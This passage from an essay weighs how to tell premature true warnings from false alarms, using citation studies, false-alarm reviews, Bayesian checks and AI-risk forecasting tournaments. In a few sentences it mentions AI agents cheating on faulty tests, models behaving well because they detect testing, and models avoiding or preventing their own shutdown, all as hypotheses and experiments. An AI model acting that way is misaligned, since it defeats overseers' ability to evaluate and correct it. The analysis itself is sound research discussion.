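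The next reason is that advanced AI seemed far off. This let researchers accept much of the argument about risk without acting on it, and failed forecasts reinforced the impression by making any predicted date look foolish. This reason ranks lower because I. J. Good's contemporaries expected human-level machines fairly soon and still did nothing.

I would rank the lack of a clear action to take third. Of the 55 interviewees whose interest in alignment research Gates recorded, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need incentives or a more specific question. The threat to work and identity comes fourth. It may have kept some researchers from looking closely, but the evidence is mostly confessions and anecdotes, and the threat grew in the same years that concern did.

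Outsider status and science fiction rank lower still. They made the warnings easy to mock, but Krueger thinks the publicity around Bostrom's book also forced researchers to engage, because they felt they had to defend themselves publicly. Extreme stakes rank last as a separate cause because they were nearly the same in all the warnings about losing control. They probably hurt the warnings' credibility when combined with thin evidence. Yampolskiy, for instance, suggests that even the tiniest probability counts against scepticism when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, but that reasoning would justify any alarm.

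### The danger of hindsight

It is easier to see in 2026 than it was in 1990 that neural networks would become powerful. Suppose that in 1990 one researcher gave a 30 percent chance that machines would prove famous open conjectures by 2026, and another gave 5 percent. Machines have now done so. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put the probability that the first had the better model at

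0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

The first researcher deserves more credit, but the second was not necessarily foolish, because events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. The credit is only for a forecast about AI's abilities. It does not extend to the central warning, because nobody knows yet whether a superintelligence would escape control.

Hindsight also changes how people read old texts and remember events. Wiener's remarks on badly stated goals now look prophetic, but in 1960 they appeared alongside passages about rebellious slaves and a vengeful genie, and readers could not know which part would last. Krueger and Bengio published their accounts of the 2010s after AI had advanced enormously, and both were trying to persuade people. The email that Krueger reproduces from the Montreal argument is better evidence than his recollections. In it he wrote that he agreed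 more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely", which is milder than his later views. The interviews from early 2022 are especially useful because Gates recorded researchers' objections before ChatGPT changed the debate.

No machine escaped human control in the second half of the twentieth century, but that does not show that ignoring the warnings in those years was sound judgement. Minsky and the other optimists of the 1960s had good reason to prepare, given their own forecasts, and they came to no harm because those forecasts were wrong.

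## How to tell a premature truth from a mistaken alarm

People who have to respond to a warning before they know whether it is true can start from the base rate for claims of that kind, then look for evidence that is more common among true warnings than false ones. Researchers have counted alleged false alarms and scientific papers that became important late, but neither count gives a base rate for warnings like those about AI.

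### How often do scientists recognise a paper late?

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, traced the citations of 450,000 articles from 1980 and found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, that drew few citations at first but many by 2000.

The figure depends on what counts as "hardly" and "heavily". In the underlying study, described in *Better Late Than Never* by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, a neglected paper had no more than one citation in its first three years. To count as highly cited later, it needed at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. When the researchers looked instead for papers with no more than two citations in five years, only 16 of the 60 were left.

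Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that such cutoffs are arbitrary, and scored 22 million papers without any. Their method draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. The score adds up how far the paper fell below that line in each year along the way:

B = sum over years of (line − citations) / (citations, or 1 if there were none).

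Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years, then peaks at 10 citations in a year. The line rises by one citation a year, so the score is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If the same peak comes after twenty years, the score is 95. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0.

Most papers had low scores, but Ke and colleagues found no gap between ordinary papers and neglected ones, and concluded that delayed recognition is "not exceptional". They also found papers that became influential more than 50 years after publication. A study that followed papers from 1980 only until 2000 could not have detected such a long delay. The two results are compatible because Glänzel and Garfield counted the papers beyond a strict cutoff, while Ke and colleagues showed that the data have no natural cutoff.

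Eugene Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition illustrates the difficulty. Mir and Ausloos found that it fails Garfield's own test for a neglected paper, because it had 21 citations by 1990. But Garfield made 16 of those citations himself. The essay easily passes a later test that excludes self-citations, since other people cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years.

We can learn little about warnings from either study. Citations measure attention, and scientists may cite a false claim often or ignore a true one. Most of the 450,000 articles also made no startling claim that anyone had reason to reject. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) is a closer comparison because it starts with neglected papers only. It estimates that about one in 1,000 papers with few or no citations in their first five years later becomes heavily cited. But this estimate measures how often neglected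 papers become popular, not how often rejected claims prove true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner that started from the opposite complaint, that governments act on warnings too quickly. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each of the 88 cases with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where no panel had reported, with national reviews and journal articles.

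Under their strict definition, regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The table gives their verdicts.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
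| Nobody had regulated the activity | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Cancer labels on saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease came back. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored.

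The figure of 4 in 88, under 5 percent, is a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a mistaken alarm that led some parents to refuse the vaccine. It isn't among the four only because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases can't be counted as real or false. Of the 32 other cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, 4 were false, or one in eight. If all eleven unregulated alarms were mistaken too, which is probably too harsh an assumption, the share would be 15 of 43, or 35 percent.

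The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed the "real" cases as well. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that even a risk that does not exist could count as real by such criteria. Hansen and Tickner accepted that other people might classify some cases differently, and published the full list so that anyone could do so.

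A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. Most came from four works by authors who thought society overreacts to such risks, so the study tests those authors' accusations of false alarm. That is useful, because at least 28 of the accusations seem to have been wrong. But a list of alleged false alarms cannot show what share of all warnings are false. That would require a record of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including the many warnings since forgotten.

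### How much a check can tell

Without such a record, any base rate for warnings of catastrophe is a guess. Suppose that one in 100 warnings is right, and that 80 percent of right warnings pass some check but only 10 percent of wrong ones do. For 10,000 warnings, the numbers are as follows.

| | Right warnings left | Wrong warnings left | Chance that a remaining warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
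| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| After a second | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| After a third | 51 | 10 | 84% |

A warning that passes one fairly good check is still very probably wrong. If it also passes a second, it is a serious possibility. But the two checks together reject 36 of the 100 correct warnings. Michael Polanyi was prepared to accept this kind of loss to keep bad papers out of journals.

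How much to trust a warning depends heavily on the initial guess about how often warnings are right. A warning that passes two checks has a 6 percent chance of being right if that guess is one in 1,000, and an 88 percent chance if it is one in 10. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to believe a warning.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the first check is whether a distinguished scientist supports the warning and the second is whether a major newspaper takes it seriously. Newspapers listen to distinguished scientists, so a wrong warning that passes the first check will often pass the second. If 60 percent of these wrong warnings pass the second check, and 90 percent of the right ones do, a warning that passes both has only about an 11 percent chance of being right.

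### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

The best-known attempt at a set of checks is the 2017 book *Warnings* by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked on national security in the White House. They examined seven cases, including the financier Bernie Madoff's fraud, in which an expert predicted a disaster and officials ignored the prediction. They call such experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

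The "Cassandra Coefficient" is a series of questions about the warning, the people who must decide, the person giving the warning and the critics, according to The Washington Times (2017). Some of its 24 criteria are obvious, such as whether the person giving the warning is a proven expert who relies on data. Others are less obvious, such as whether they have an off-putting personality.

Accounts differ on what the coefficient measures. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes it as a way to assess the risk that decision-makers will ignore a prediction. A co-author told Big Think that it can begin to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little". These are different things, because people are likely to ignore an outlandish warning whether or not it is true. Outlandishness may therefore help predict that officials will neglect a warning but be poor evidence of whether they should listen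 to it.

Seven accurate warnings can at best be used to estimate how often accurate warnings have some feature (the 80 percent in the example above), not how often mistaken ones do (the 10 percent). If most mistaken alarms also come from stubborn experts with plenty of data, the criteria are useless for telling accurate warnings from mistaken ones. The book discusses a few failed warnings, including the prediction of mass famines from the 1970s onwards, but only briefly.

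Bayesian Investor, a blogger who chooses investments for a living, tried out the criteria in *Book review* (2018). The blogger scored the warnings about Madoff high for the people giving them but low for the warning itself and for the critics, and concluded that the method would have given them fairly low priority. Those warnings were correct, and the book uses them as an example. The blogger then reached "a firm 'maybe'" on each of several other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda's plans to attack the United States and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water.

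Clarke and Eddy also asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra. He told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. Clarke's favourite test is hard to apply to this warning. According to MIT News, Clarke thinks people with a sound warning give their data to other experts and challenge them to find the mistake. In 2017 Yudkowsky could offer arguments but hardly any data, because there was no superintelligence to measure.

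Another criterion is whether critics commit what the book calls the "Now Is Not the Time" fallacy. Yudkowsky's warning meets this criterion, since many of his critics called the worry premature. But sensible people also say this about dangers that really are remote or imaginary, so counting the objection in the warning's favour assumes that the objection is wrong.

Bayesian Investor thought Clarke and Eddy's chapter on Yudkowsky was better than most lay summaries but found a significant error in it, the claim that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, only 29 percent gave the argument for such an explosion more than a 60 percent chance of being broadly correct.

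### Splitting a warning and putting dates on it

A more promising approach is to break a warning into claims that people can test separately. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) introduces a scheme for classifying AI predictions and tools for judging them, and applies these to five examples, including Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field and Stephen Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

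Splitting a warning into separate claims keeps evidence for one from being counted as evidence for another. Suppose a warning requires two claims to be true. The first has a 50 percent chance, and the second has a 10 percent chance if the first is true, so the whole warning has a 5 percent chance. Proving the first claim raises that only to 10 percent. The mathematical results of 2026 have had roughly this effect on the AI warnings, because they concern ability and not control.

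It also forces critics to say which step they reject. The 2009 AAAI panel never did, so later evidence could not confirm or refute its reasons.

A claim with a date attached is even more useful because it can be proved wrong. In discussions held in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptics and people worried about AI to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

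The institute illustrated how such a question works with a worried person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent. This person thinks some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. These numbers have to balance:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

If either answer would make this person more worried, their estimate of 25 percent was already too low. Likewise, a sceptic who would find every result reassuring started with an estimate that was too high. An indicator tests a view only if the person who holds that view can say in advance which result would count against it.

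Even good indicators would settle only part of the disagreement. The institute calculated that learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. None of the questions it examined that would be settled by 2030 could explain most of the disagreement.

### Experiments on existing systems

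Experiments can connect a warning to systems that already exist, as Ernest Hook advised anyone with a premature claim to do. Their main advantage is that they can persuade people who, like the institute's sceptics, distrust long arguments.

An experiment should change people's minds only to the extent that the two sides expected different results. Programmers have long known that software exploits badly written tests, so someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control could also have predicted that AI agents would cheat on a faulty test. The cheating experiments of 2026 should therefore do little to change that person's mind. A more informative experiment would test for something sceptics say will not happen, such as a model quietly preventing its own shutdown to finish an ordinary task, without having been told to protect itself.

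Reassuring results need more caution. Suppose an unsafe model behaves well in a test 90 percent of the time, because it can usually tell that it is being tested, and a safe model behaves well 99 percent of the time. A tester who first thinks the two equally likely should lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50 to 48 percent after good behaviour, but raise it to 91 percent after bad behaviour. Repeating the test helps only if the model might slip up the next time.

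The cost of testing a claim also matters. Cold fusion was easy to test, and many laboratories did so within months, while Leo Szilard could not raise about £2,000 to look for a chain reaction. A community that wants to find the rare true warning should be willing to fund cheap experiments even when it doubts the claims they test.

### What happened when opponents argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether structured argument brings people closer to the truth. Its 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and months of discussion changed few minds. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by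 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
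| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would raise that to about 65 to 1.

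Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, but combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

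The institute found no link between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so an outsider cannot yet use the accuracy scores to decide whom to believe about extinction. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

In the institute's 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the public attention AI risk had received since GPT-4. The project also showed more precisely where the two groups disagreed. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close,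 at 40 and 30 percent respectively.

These groups were not representative samples. The institute found its worried participants through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. But the small effect of argument does not seem unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done research with an opponent, about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. People arguing about superintelligence usually cannot run a study together, as many of those scholars could, so finding out exactly where they disagree may be the best result they can expect.

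### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

None of these checks is likely to produce certainty in time to be useful, but people do not need certainty to act. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution costing 1 unit would halve that loss. If p is the probability of the disaster, the precaution pays whenever

p × 500 > 1,

which means whenever p is above 0.2 percent. In the earlier example, a warning that had passed one check was right 7.5 percent of the time. Someone could reasonably say "this is probably a false alarm" and take the precaution anyway, because it would save 37.5 units on average.

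More expensive precautions need better evidence. The table uses the same disaster and assumes that each precaution would halve the loss.

| Cost of the precaution | Pays if the probability is above | When it becomes worthwhile in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Before any check |
| 10 | 2% | After one check |
| 50 | 10% | After two checks |
| 250 | 50% | After three checks |

This is a reason to respond to warnings in stages, starting with cheap research and keeping costly measures for warnings that survive it. People who disagree about the probability can also sometimes agree on what to do. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered even a 1 percent risk high. One thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. Such a sceptic could support research and safety tests. A long halt to AI development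 is harder to agree on, because it could mean losing a great deal of medical progress and income.

Some philosophers argue that risk assessors cannot keep belief and action apart, because they must consider how harmful a mistake would be when deciding how much evidence is enough to call something dangerous. MacGillivray (2019) criticises this argument and defends value-neutral assessment. Neutrality is easier to maintain when assessors can report a probability, such as 7.5 percent, and leave the decision to others. If they may only say "safe" or "dangerous", they have to choose a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what is at stake.

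The swine flu case in Hansen and Tickner's study shows both the strength and the weakness of acting early. In January 1976 twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have halved losses on that scale, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 to 7 percent. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, so the decision was defensible.

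The epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme after 40 million vaccinations because of reports that some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases had been reported, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. The simple calculation had not included harm from the precaution.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the government's disease centre and a few colleagues reportedly rejected this because distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but the committee's minutes record no real discussion of the idea. Researchers in England had also given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. That was weak evidence, but it was a reason to consider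 stockpiling more seriously.

American regulators found a better middle course on nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have lowered the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. In 1978 the regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals.

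### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If the possible loss is large enough, the rule for acting justifies a precaution at any probability above zero. Suppose a stranger says he will destroy a trillion lives unless somebody gives him five dollars. He is very unlikely to be telling the truth, but he can always make up for that by threatening more lives. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. Critics of the AI warnings say the extinction argument works in the same way, and anyone who accepts it will have to obey everyone who predicts doom.

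One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, say one in 10,000. People do this all the time, but as a strict rule it fails when small risks add up. If a country has 1,000 chemical plants and each has a one in 20,000 chance of a disaster every year, every plant falls below the cutoff, but the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5 percent a year.

Another reply is that we should assign a claim a lower probability the larger the loss it predicts, because exaggerating is easy. This works well against the stranger, who offers no evidence and can change the number whenever he likes. It works less well when the size of the harm follows from the proposed mechanism. Szilard's bomb would be enormously powerful because a chain reaction doubles at each step. Anyone who accepted the chain reaction had no further reason to doubt the bomb's power, so it would have been a mistake to consider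 the idea less likely because the predicted explosion was so large.

A precaution may also cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Stopping AI research in one country might avert a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful developer elsewhere get ahead. The value of stopping depends on the difference between the probability that it prevents a disaster and the probability that it causes one. When both are around one in a billion and are imagined rather than based on evidence, nobody can tell which is larger, and multiplying by a vast loss only increases the uncertainty. A precaution is worth considering when there is evidence about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

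Precautions also compete for money, even when each would be worth funding on its own. A government with a limited budget has to compare how much each one is expected to save per unit spent, so the stranger's five dollars has to compete with asteroid surveys and vaccine research. This does not remove the problem entirely, because a sufficiently huge imaginary loss would still rank first. The government also has to require some evidence for the probability of each loss.

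The AI warnings need these replies less than critics suppose, because few people in the debate put the risk anywhere near one in a billion. The sceptics' final median in the 2023 project was 0.12 percent by 2100, or about one in 800. Engineers routinely work with smaller probabilities. A 1975 American study, cited by Hansen and Tickner, put the chance of a nuclear accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per year of reactor operation, and people accept that it is reasonable to build safety systems against such odds. Reactor engineers can check their estimates against the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the sceptics' one in 800 and the worried group's one in five are both largely judgement. A precaution that makes sense if the risk is one in five may be far too expensive if it is one in 800.
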